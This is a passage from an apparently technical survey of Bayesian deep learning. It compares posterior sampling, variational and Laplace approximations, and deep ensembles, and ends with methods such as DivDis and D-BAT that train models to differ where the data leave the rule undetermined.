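A prior that looks neutral about a network's weights can strongly favour certain functions. For example, a network with a single hidden unit computes f(x) = v × max(0, wx). If v and w have Gaussian priors centred on zero, w is negative in half of all draws, so half of the prior probability falls on functions that are zero for every positive x. Wider networks average out such effects. As a hidden layer grows infinitely wide, with its weights scaled down to match, the implied prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process.

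Exact Bayesian prediction requires averaging over every setting of the network's weights. Even the small network that Grogan and colleagues used has 963 weights, and trying ten values for each would mean 10⁹⁶³ combinations. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior.

The posterior is hard to approximate because its high-probability regions are separated. In a network trained on the cow and camel photographs, weights in some regions implement the animal rule and weights in others implement the background rule, while the weights in between fit the photographs poorly. A good approximation would cover both kinds of region in proportion to their posterior probability.

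### Approximating the posterior of a network

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through weight space so that, in the long run, they spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version repeatedly proposes a random change to the weights. It always accepts a change to a more probable setting, and accepts a change to a setting that is, for example, a third as probable one time in three. In a large network, almost every random change leads to a much less probable setting, so this version barely moves.

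Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes better proposals. It treats the negative logarithm of the posterior as the height of a landscape, so probable weights lie in valleys. It then places an imaginary ball at the current weights, gives it a random push and uses the slope of the landscape to simulate how the ball would roll without friction. The ball's position when the simulation ends is the next proposal. A perfect simulation would conserve the ball's energy, and the method would accept every proposal. If numerical errors raise the energy by 0.1, it accepts the proposal with probability e⁻⁰·¹, about 0.90.

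Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the true posterior if it has unlimited time and suitable settings. But every small step of the simulation needs the slope over the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation. An ordinary push will also rarely carry the ball over a high ridge, so a chain that starts among the background rules may stay there through even the longest practical run.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer picks a simple family of distributions q, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and an optimiser adjusts their means and widths to maximise

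average of log p(D | w) over q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is higher when q favours weights w that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the first term minus the second also brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows, under a measure that heavily penalises q for covering settings that are improbable under the posterior. If the posterior has two separate peaks, q therefore tends to settle on one of them.

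Independent bell curves also leave out correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because a change in one can largely be offset by a change in the other. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and so a standard deviation of about 0.44, less than half the correct value.

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained to the top of a posterior peak, measures how sharply the posterior curves there, and fits a bell curve with the same curvature. For a single weight, a curvature of 4 in the negative log posterior gives a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a million weights, the curvature is a table with 10¹² entries, so engineers simplify the table or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Because the bell curve describes only one peak, a Laplace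 approximation around a background rule captures uncertainty about that rule's exact weights but gives almost no probability to the animal rule.

Dropout sampling takes even less computation. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting. In dropout sampling, they leave it on afterwards, so 100 passes through the network give 100 somewhat different answers to average. Under certain assumptions, this is a form of variational inference. However, the spread of these answers depends directly on the share of units the engineer chooses to switch off. If a unit contributes 2 to the output, with the usual rescaling its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.67 at 10% dropout and 2 at 50%. The same trained weights give the same spread whether they came from a hundred examples or a million.

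Grogan and colleagues compared several methods on a fluid dynamics problem. An exact Gaussian process was the most accurate, followed by a deep ensemble, variational inference and dropout sampling. This ranking comes from a tiny network with two inputs, so it is weak evidence of how well each method would represent competing rules in a large network.

### GFlowNets: sampling explicit hypotheses

Some hypotheses are easier to describe as discrete objects, such as a diagram of causes and effects or a rule in a formal language, than as settings of a network's weights. There are often far too many of these objects to list. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a neural network that learns to build such objects one step at a time. Training adjusts the probability of each step until the network produces every finished object with a probability proportional to a chosen reward. If the reward is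 the prior times the likelihood, the finished objects are samples from the posterior.

For example, in the number game with the unequal prior, the rewards of "even numbers", "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" are in the ratio 1 to 4,823 to 20. Suppose the GFlowNet first chooses between "even numbers" and "powers of two", and after "powers of two" either stops or adds "except 32". The "powers of two" branch has 4,843/4,844 of the total reward, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet takes it with that probability. It then stops with probability 4,823/4,843. The product of these probabilities is 4,823/4,844, or 0.996, which is the posterior weight of "powers of two" in the table.

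Because a GFlowNet builds each hypothesis from scratch, it doesn't have to pass through improbable ones to get from one good hypothesis to another, as a Markov chain does. But it learns only from the hypotheses it builds during training. If it never builds a certain kind of good hypothesis, its samples can leave that kind out, and the samples won't show that anything is missing.

### Language models as proposers of hypotheses

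Someone has to supply the hypotheses, or at least the language for building them. Tenenbaum wrote his list for the number game by hand, which would be hopeless for the full range of ideas that people can have. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, let a language model suggest them instead:

1. Show the language model the examples and have it complete a description of the hidden concept, many times over.
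2. Translate each description into a short Python program, and run the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 to find the members of the set.
3. Remove duplicates and weight each remaining concept by prior times likelihood.
4. Add up the weights of the concepts that contain a new number.

The likelihood is the same as in the table above, except for a small allowance for noise. For the prior, Ellis first used the probability that another language model assigned to the description. He then fitted a prior to people's ratings, and with it the model matched held-out ratings much more closely. The method needed only 50 to 100 proposals, compared with Tenenbaum's 5,083 hypotheses. When the language model had to suggest concepts without seeing the examples, the match to people's ratings was poor, because its guesses rarely fitted the data.

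Ellis also tested the method on 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, which 1,596 people had tried to learn. With 100 proposals for each batch of examples, the method explained 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of human accuracy. A rival program, which took about a billion steps to search a hand-built logical language, matched people slightly less well. That language could not express "shapes with the majority colour", a concept that people and Ellis's method both learned quickly.

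The method can weigh only the hypotheses that the language model proposes, so it can make a bad prediction even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly. If the model suggested "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32" but missed "powers of two", the ratio of 1 to 20 would give the contrived set a weight of 0.95, and the probability for 32 would drop from 0.996 to 0.05.

Later systems revise their proposals as evidence arrives. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a small pool of hypotheses, each written in words and as a program. After each example, a language model revises some of them, Bayes' rule reweights the pool, and a resampling step drops weak hypotheses and copies strong ones. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, the method with five proposals per step was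 better at predicting which rules people found hard than an earlier program with up to 500,000.

A small pool of hypotheses also makes the order of the examples matter. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to think of numbers around 30, and keep that idea when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes late, they settle on multiples of three and disregard 31. The model of Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduces this effect. Exact Bayesian inference with the same likelihood would not, because the order in which likelihoods are multiplied doesn't change the posterior. The effect therefore supports the model as an account of human thinking, but it also shows that a small pool can give an inaccurate posterior.

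The weights can matter more than the number of candidates. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) had a language model look for a hidden rule in lists of four whole numbers. The rule was whether the sum of the digits is even. The best of five independent runs always scored 100%, but when all five had an equal vote, the wrong rules outvoted the right one and average accuracy was 67.2%. A pool of ten rules weighted by their fit to the data scored 100% in all three repetitions, but took about three times as long to run.

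In this method, each mistake on a recent example divides a rule's weight by 19. By the end of training, a rule with ten more mistakes than another has about one six-trillionth of the other's weight. This works because the wrong rules made mistakes on the training data. If two rules fit every example, as the animal and background rules do, reweighting by fit does not favour either one.

The prior should then determine the choice, but Zhang and colleagues could not calculate the language model's probability for a whole written rule. They left the prior out of the weights, so it affects the result only through which rules the model tends to suggest. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) shows when such a shortcut is sound for scientific models written as programs. Weighting by likelihood alone is correct if the language model proposes each program with the probability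 the prior assigns to it. This weighting becomes approximate when the proposals also depend on feedback from earlier attempts, as they do in practice.

Other researchers have used the same method in agents that act. An agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) keeps 20 candidate theories of how a game works and updates them using its own play and other players' advice. An agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) keeps 25 rules in plain English about arrangements of blocks and uses their weights to choose its next experiment.

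All these systems do the weighting outside the language model, on the assumption that the model can't do it reliably. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested that assumption. One test uses invented classes of protein and invented experiments for telling them apart, so that the model can't rely on memory. After each result, the researchers compared the model's stated probabilities with the exact posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, language models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct posterior even where it has no exact formula.

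Separate software to weigh the hypotheses may therefore soon be unnecessary. Someone must still choose the prior. Filbry and colleagues had to fix it themselves, because without a prior there is no correct posterior to compare the answers with.

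## Is an ensemble a sample from the posterior, and does the difference matter?

Posterior sampling and deep ensembles both predict by averaging the outputs of several networks, and differ only in how they obtain those networks. A sampler draws weights in proportion to their posterior probability, whereas each ensemble member comes from ordinary training, which stops at a nearby peak of the posterior.

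This peak is usually a peak of the posterior. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the training loss, and minimising the penalised loss is the same as maximising the posterior density under a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

### The case for calling ensembles Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that ensembles approximate Bayesian model averaging, often better than methods labelled Bayesian. In their view, the goal is an accurate predictive distribution, which doesn't require a faithful sample from the posterior. Two settings of the weights from the same region of weight space tend to compute nearly the same function, so the second adds much less to the average than a network from a different region would.

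They tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 combined chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a nearly exact reference. An ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as the reference in the gaps between clusters of data, and it came closer to the reference as they added members. Variational inference, which stayed in one region, was far too confident in the gaps, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped.

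Some AI safety researchers make the stronger claim that training N networks from random starting weights should be roughly equivalent to drawing N samples from the posterior. They treat the distribution of starting weights as the prior and, as a simplification, treat the posterior as that distribution restricted to networks that do well on the training data. The claim is a prediction about how networks learn, and nobody has proved it.

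### Why more members do not lead to the posterior

McAfee and Barnes explain that even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the true posterior, because its members lie only at the posterior's peaks. Suppose a network has a single weight whose posterior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every successful training run ends at 0, so a hundred ensemble members would have no spread, while a hundred posterior samples would have a standard deviation of about 1.

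When the posterior has several peaks, the share of ensemble members at each one depends on how many starting points lead there. Suppose weights that implement the animal rule have 75% of the posterior probability, but 95% of random starts lead to the background rule. The ensemble would then give the animal rule a weight of about 5%. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) lists this fault and two others: several runs can end at the same peak, and the ensemble discards competing models close to each peak.

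Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe both approaches as ways of choosing a distribution Q over weights to minimise

average loss under Q + λ × D(Q, P)

Here P is a reference distribution, D measures how far Q is from it, and λ sets how much that distance counts. If the loss is the negative log likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is 1, then P is the prior and the unique best Q is the posterior. The objective for standard ensembles has no second term, so if two settings of the weights fit equally well, a 50/50 split between them is as good as 90/10 or 100/0.

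Wild and colleagues restore a unique target by training the members jointly and adding a term that pushes them apart. But McAfee and Barnes note that ensembles with such guarantees have not beaten plain ones in practice. This may be because plain training already finds many different peaks.

### A prior learned from the data

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that an ensemble's average is an exact Bayesian average, provided the prior may depend on the data. Empirical Bayes methods learn the prior instead of fixing it in advance. The proof uses the prior that makes the data most probable, which is the one with the highest average likelihood.

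Suppose there are only three hypotheses: the animal rule and the background rule, each with a likelihood of 0.8, and a poor rule with a likelihood of 0.2.

| Prior (animal, background, poor) | Average likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |

A prior's marginal likelihood is the average likelihood of its hypotheses, weighted by the prior, so it is highest when the prior puts all its weight on the best-fitting hypotheses. Those hypotheses all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is one such prior, with equal weight on each member.

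This does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who assume a fixed prior, but it is a weak justification for trusting an ensemble's weights. The last two rows of the table are equally good by this standard, although one treats the two rules as equally probable and the other favours the animal rule by nine to one. Learning the prior from the data shows only which hypotheses fit, which an engineer with several candidates already knows. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong, because applying Bayes' rule then leaves it unchanged.

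### The 2021 sampling experiments

Whether the difference matters in practice has to be tested, and for years nobody could test it on networks of realistic size because sampling from their posteriors took too much computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips to sample from the posterior of a 20-layer network, using about 41,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each sample took 70,248 small simulation steps. Three chains produced 720 samples in total, with as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

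The table compares the samples with an ensemble of 50 networks, a single network and variational inference. "Agreement" is the share of images on which a method's top answer matched the sampler's. For the sampler itself, agreement compares one chain with the other two.

| | Sampler | Ensemble of 50 | Variational inference | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 89.6% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 83.4% |
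| Agreement, ordinary images | 94.0% | 91.5% | 88.8% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 70.9% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Agreement, corrupted images | 86.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.0% |

On ordinary images, the ensemble agreed with the sampler almost as often as the sampler's own chains agreed with each other, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's view. The gap was wider on corrupted images, where the sampler, considered the gold standard, was six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble and no more accurate than a single network.

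The chains may not have covered the whole posterior. A standard check found that about 91% of the predicted probabilities varied little more across chains than within a single chain, but some individual weights clearly failed it. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) notes that other researchers have since questioned whether the chains fully explored the true posterior. The experiment is five years old and used a network that was small even then, so it is best read as evidence about a mechanism. A second paper, published the same year as the experiment, identified that mechanism.

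### Weights that the data leave undetermined

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the poor result on corrupted images. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while the correct labelling rule stays the same. In the worst case it cites, heavily pixelated photographs, the sampled network was 44% accurate and an ordinarily trained one 69%.

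Their simplest example uses pictures of handwritten digits, in which the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight, and the result is always zero, so the weight has no effect on the likelihood. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, however many digits the network is trained on. Each posterior sample has random weights on the corners, whereas ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets them to zero.

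Suppose noise raises 100 corner pixels from 0 to 1, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1. The pixels' combined contribution to a hidden unit has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1 across the posterior samples. In the network with the penalty, their contribution is zero. Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the problem, because hidden units replace negative totals with zero. If a unit's other inputs add up to 0, its average output across the samples is about 0.40 when it should be 0. The errors would cancel in a model that is linear in its weights, and the paper notes that such models largely avoid the problem.

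The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy some linear relation, even if no single pixel is constant. Complete correlation is one example. Suppose a linear model scores photographs using two features, shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and ground (+1 for grass, −1 for sand), and a positive score means "cow". The two features are equal in every training photograph, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, say 2.

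| Weight on shape | Weight on ground | Score for a cow on grass | Score for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Training with a penalty on squared weights always gives the first row, so every member of an ensemble of such models would be the same undecided compromise. Posterior samples also include the other two rows, one of which classifies the cow on sand as a cow and the other as a camel. Exact sampling keeps rival rules in the average because the data don't rule them out, and it keeps random weights on the corner pixels for the same reason. This helps when the undetermined feature might matter and hurts when the feature is noise.

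Ensembles avoid the damage on corrupted images because their members are peaks of the posterior, where the penalty has pushed the weights that the data don't determine to zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues point out that without the penalty these weights stay at their random starting values. An ensemble trained that way resembles a posterior sample, at least in the directions the data leave undetermined.

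In their own experiments, with smaller networks, sampling did worse than ensembles on most kinds of corruption. On digits altered by fog or changed brightness, one version of the Bayesian network was no more accurate than random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. A new prior made sampling competitive with ensembles, although on images with altered contrast sampling still did worse than a single ordinary network. This prior allows little variation in first-layer weights along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, so noise in those directions has little effect.

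### Newer comparisons

Jordahn and colleagues asked whether an ensemble improves if each member becomes a small Bayesian model. They trained each network 30 times and used three methods to fit a distribution around each set of trained weights. They compared plain and Bayesian ensembles of up to 20 members on two sets of photographs, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules.

The Bayesian versions were better for one network or a few, but with about ten or more members, plain ensembles usually gave better probabilities on ordinary test data. Among five methods, with 1 the best rank, plain networks ranked 4.6 on average as single networks and 2.2 in ensembles of 20. The best Bayesian method for single networks went from 1.4 to 3.1. In a follow-up on the photographs, shrinking the fitted distributions towards the original weights almost always improved the large Bayesian ensembles.

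The Bayesian ensembles kept a very small lead outside the training distribution, where Jordahn and colleagues measured detection, or how well a model's confidence separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The 2021 sampler also did slightly better than its rival ensemble at detection. The chance that it was less confident about a random photograph from a different collection than about a familiar one was 0.857, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. For house numbers, the figures were 0.881 and 0.853. The sampler was less accurate than the ensemble at labelling corrupted versions of familiar objects, but that is a different skill from detection, so the two studies don't conflict.

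These comparisons do not show that the true posterior is worse than a large ensemble on ordinary data. The three methods are crude, two of them treat only the last layer as uncertain, and the researchers tuned each member separately. Members that are well calibrated on their own can be underconfident when averaged.

Sampling also takes much less computation than it did in 2021. *Position* (2026) argues that sampling is now practical for neural networks, and attributes earlier failures to samplers that were slow in high dimensions and hard to configure. One recent approach starts the sampler from the members of a trained ensemble. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that this took about 25% more computation than training the ensemble and gave better predictions than the Laplace approximation or variational inference, though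 on networks with about 700 weights.

Running a sampler from ensemble members can improve only slightly on the ensemble. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested two samplers this way on 30 tabular datasets. One improved the ensemble's score for probabilistic predictions by between 0.07% and 0.42%, depending on model size and the amount of data. The other lowered the score in five of six comparisons.

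### What a small ensemble can miss

Even if ensemble members were perfect posterior samples, five would be very few. Suppose hypotheses with a combined posterior weight of p give a certain answer, such as "camel" for a cow on sand. The probability that none of N independent samples gives that answer is (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Posterior weight p | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
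| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An ensemble of the usual size is more likely than not to miss an answer that has a 10% posterior probability.

The calculation also works backwards. If all N samples agree, the largest dissenting weight that would still produce such agreement at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This is the upper limit on the dissent at 95% confidence:

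- 5 samples: about 45%
- 10 samples: about 26%
- 100 samples: about 3%

For large N the limit is close to 3/N, so it takes about 3,000 unanimous samples to rule out a dissenting weight of one in a thousand. When someone can list the hypotheses and calculate their weights, as in the number game, they can find a low-weight one without sampling.

A real ensemble can miss a dissenting hypothesis more often than the table suggests. The probability in the formula should be the chance that a training run finds that hypothesis, which may be far below its posterior weight. If the weight is 10% but only one run in a thousand finds it, five members all miss it with probability 0.995. Agreement among members then helps bound how often training finds a dissenting hypothesis, but is little evidence about the posterior. Samples from a single Markov chain have a related problem, because successive samples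 resemble each other and so carry less information than the same number of independent samples.

### Do explicit Bayesian methods add anything?

AI safety researchers have debated whether explicitly Bayesian learners are worth developing when ensembles are so simple. Both sides largely accept that under a network's usual prior, an ideal Bayesian learner should behave much like a very large ensemble. They disagree about what else the Bayesian approach might offer.

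The first possible advantage of representing the posterior more directly is that it could take less computation, since an ensemble might need thousands of members to include a rare hypothesis. The evidence for this is thin so far. The most careful sampling run used far more computation than the 50 networks it was compared with, and modern samplers that need less computation have mostly shown small gains on small problems.

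A Bayesian learner may also be easier to prove things about. Sceptics reply that any guarantee about new inputs needs assumptions about the prior and the data, for example that the prior gives the correct hypothesis a reasonable weight. Those assumptions are hardest to check in unfamiliar situations, where the guarantee would be most useful.

Explicit weights would let a user examine rare events, for example by asking what is likely to happen if an AI system carries out a particular complicated plan. A user could also choose how probable a worrying hypothesis must be before the system takes it into account. The sceptics doubt that very small weights are useful, because some improbable hypothesis will predict harm from almost any action, and a system that heeded every such hypothesis would never act.

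The last advantage is a prior that people can inspect and change. Sceptics agree that this would be valuable, but they think most of the value comes from hypotheses that people can understand, which an ensemble of understandable models would also provide. They add that if someone knows of a better prior, engineers can turn it into a penalty in the training loss and train networks in the ordinary way.

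They object more generally that none of these advantages by itself improves generalisation. If the prior and the data together favour the background rule, a perfect sampler will favour it too. Defenders answer that ordinary networks often put far too much weight on one pattern when several fit, and that an ensemble of five does little to correct this. They want a method that keeps track of every plausible alternative.

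The corner-pixel example weakens one part of the sceptics' case. Penalised training and exact sampling can start from the same prior and still behave very differently on new inputs, so a penalty is not always a substitute for a posterior. But the example supports the general objection, because more exact sampling made the networks less accurate on corrupted images, and recovering most of the lost accuracy required a different prior.

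## How can candidates be made to differ where the data are silent?

To obtain candidates that an ordinary ensemble would miss, engineers can add a term to the training loss that rewards the members for differing. Rewarding different answers on the training examples conflicts with fitting their labels. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an older method, negative correlation learning, on small artificial datasets with large gaps between the training points. A weak reward had no effect, and a strong one reduced one of the two models to random guessing. At carefully tuned settings in between, the models' boundaries differed among the training points but not in the gaps.

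Newer methods reward models for differing from each other away from the training examples. Some compare how the models' outputs would change if a training input changed slightly, which needs no further data. Others compare the models' outputs on unlabelled inputs, preferably from the target distribution.

### Different slopes at the training points

A model's input gradient gives how much its output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The gradient of the previous section's linear cow and camel model, which has one feature for shape and one for ground, is its two weights. Models with the same output at a training example can have different gradients there, so their outputs diverge as the input changes.

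Ross and colleagues call two models f and g locally independent if the small change to the input that raises g fastest leaves f unchanged. For a tiny step ε along the gradient of g, the change in f is about

f(x + ε∇g) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f · ∇g

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. The training loss is therefore

ordinary loss of every member + λ × sum over pairs of members of the average of cos²(∇f, ∇g)

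The squared cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions, and 0 when they are at right angles. The number λ sets how much the difference counts.

Suppose again that the training data fix only the sum of the two weights, at 2.

| Model 1 (shape, ground) | Model 2 (shape, ground) | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.2 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
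| (3, −1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 |

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights gives two copies of (1, 1). A pure animal rule, (2, 0), and a pure background rule, (0, 2), are at right angles. But (3, −1) and (0.5, 1.5) are also at right angles, although both models mix the features, so the new term does not by itself separate the rules. In this example the penalty on large weights would favour the pure pair, whose squared weights add up to 8, over the mixed pair, whose squared weights add up to 12.5.

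The researchers tested the method with small networks on five standard datasets, training on the half of the examples closest to the average and testing on the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Compared with an ordinary ensemble, the method raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, and changed it by at most 0.01 on the other three. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, the method made no difference with over a million records, but raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000. This makes sense if less data leaves more generalisations open.

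Comparing the intensive-care models with each other was also useful. Ordinary networks associated high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused clinicians because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. When the researchers trained the networks to differ, one associated high creatinine with a higher risk. The ordinary networks had been relying on other signs of kidney failure, such as blood urea nitrogen, and the data did not determine which of these overlapping measurements a model should use.

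Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, looked for alternative models in METABRIC, a collection of gene data from breast tumours. They trained models one after another and penalised each new model for giving large weights to the 25 most important genes of any earlier one. Ten ordinary models shared nine of their top 25 genes. The three new models had no top genes in common, and their test accuracies of 82%, 78% and 81% were within the range of the ordinary models. The third new model, however, scored about seven times worse than the ordinary models on a loss that penalises the use of many genes. The experiment is small, and it compared the models' top genes rather than their predictions. Genes often vary together, so models that rely on different genes could still make nearly the same predictions for new patients.

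Gradients raise a similar difficulty with images. Most combinations of pixels look like noise, and real photographs vary in relatively few ways. Ross and colleagues point out that two models can have gradients at right angles and still behave identically on all realistic inputs. They suggest measuring gradients only along directions in which the data vary, but this requires estimating those directions first.

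### Finding the ignored parts of an image

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) applied a similar penalty to image classifiers, using the dot product of the gradients instead of the squared cosine. They tested it on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the training data, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. In each of four test sets, they randomised three of the pictures, so only a model that used the remaining one could exceed 50% accuracy.

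| Best model on each test | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models trained to differ | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 models trained to differ | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All the ordinary models used only the digit. The penalty produced models that used each of the other pictures, but even 96 models did not quite match networks trained with only one predictive picture.

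These figures assume an oracle, someone who already knows which model does best on each test. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this and add that choosing a model for a new distribution always requires information beyond the training data. An oracle score shows that the collection contains a good candidate, but not that a user could find it. It can also make a large collection look better than it is. If the scores of 64 models differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best would typically be nearly 5 points above the average.

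The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. In one test, the training images showed people doing six activities in typical places, and the test images showed the same activities elsewhere. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, but two simpler penalties that do not reward difference reached 67.0%. On a benchmark with four styles of image, including cartoons and sketches, the oracle's choice improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. To check that this was not luck, the researchers tested the models that did best on one style on a different dataset. The AUC there was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best ordinary model, so at least some of the improvement was real.

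### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled data

Unlabelled target data make the problem easier. For example, unlabelled photographs of cows in the desert show an engineer where a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background give different predictions.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis, in which one network has several output heads. Training minimises

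ordinary loss of every head + λ₁ × sum over pairs of heads of MI(i, j) + λ₂ × sum over heads of KL(label shares of head ‖ expected label shares)

The first term uses the labelled data and the other two compare the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. MI(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers, or how much one answer reveals about the other:

MI(i, j) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

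It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often that pair would occur if the heads were independent, and equals zero when the heads are independent. The last term in the loss stops a head from giving every unlabelled input the same label, which would also make that head independent of the others. In a simple two-dimensional test, both heads first learned much the same function as an ordinary network, then diverged while still fitting the labelled data.

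A method called D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, trains separate models one after another. The first model trains in the ordinary way. The second also has to fit the labelled data, but for each unlabelled input it incurs the extra loss

−log( p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) )

The sum in brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its predicted probabilities. For example, if their probabilities for "cow" are 0.9 and 0.2, they disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the loss is 0.30.

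The justification for this loss is a worst-case bound. If the true rule fits the training data, the first model's error on the target distribution cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any rule that also fits. Suppose the first model has learned the background rule and all four kinds of photograph are equally common. The animal rule disagrees with it on half of them, and the other two consistent rules each disagree with it on a quarter, so the model's error is at most one half. D-BAT estimates this bound without target labels by looking for the candidate that disagrees most with the first model.

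### Independence and opposition

Models can disagree without using different features. A head that outputs "camel" for grass and "cow" for sand disagrees with the background rule on every photograph, but it still uses only the background. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information to avoid this. If one head always outputs the opposite of another, each output can be predicted from the other, so their mutual information is as high as for two identical heads.

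The table gives the loss (lower is better) on unlabelled photographs when the first head has learned the background rule and both heads predict with 99% confidence. "Mixed" means that all four kinds of photograph are equally common, and "mismatched" means that there are only cows on sand and camels on grass.

| Second head | DivDis, mixed | D-BAT, mixed | DivDis, mismatched | D-BAT, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
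| Background rule again | 0.60 | 3.92 | 0.60 | 3.92 |
| Animal rule | 0 | 1.97 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Opposite of background rule | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

On mixed photographs, the mutual information is lowest for the animal rule, as intended. The D-BAT loss is lowest for the opposite of the background rule, but that opposite rule is wrong on every training photograph. A network can still get a low total loss by learning to tell the two sets of photographs apart, then answering correctly on the training set and reversing the background rule on the mixed set. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't produce useful diversity if telling the datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

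On mismatched photographs, the animal rule gives the same answers as the opposite of the background rule, but only the animal rule fits the training data, so D-BAT should find it. However, on these photographs the animal rule has no less mutual information with the background rule than a second copy of the background rule would.

### How well do the methods work?

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of water and land. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched training image, so the background predicted every training label. They then gave each method two candidates and measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

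| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Method of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

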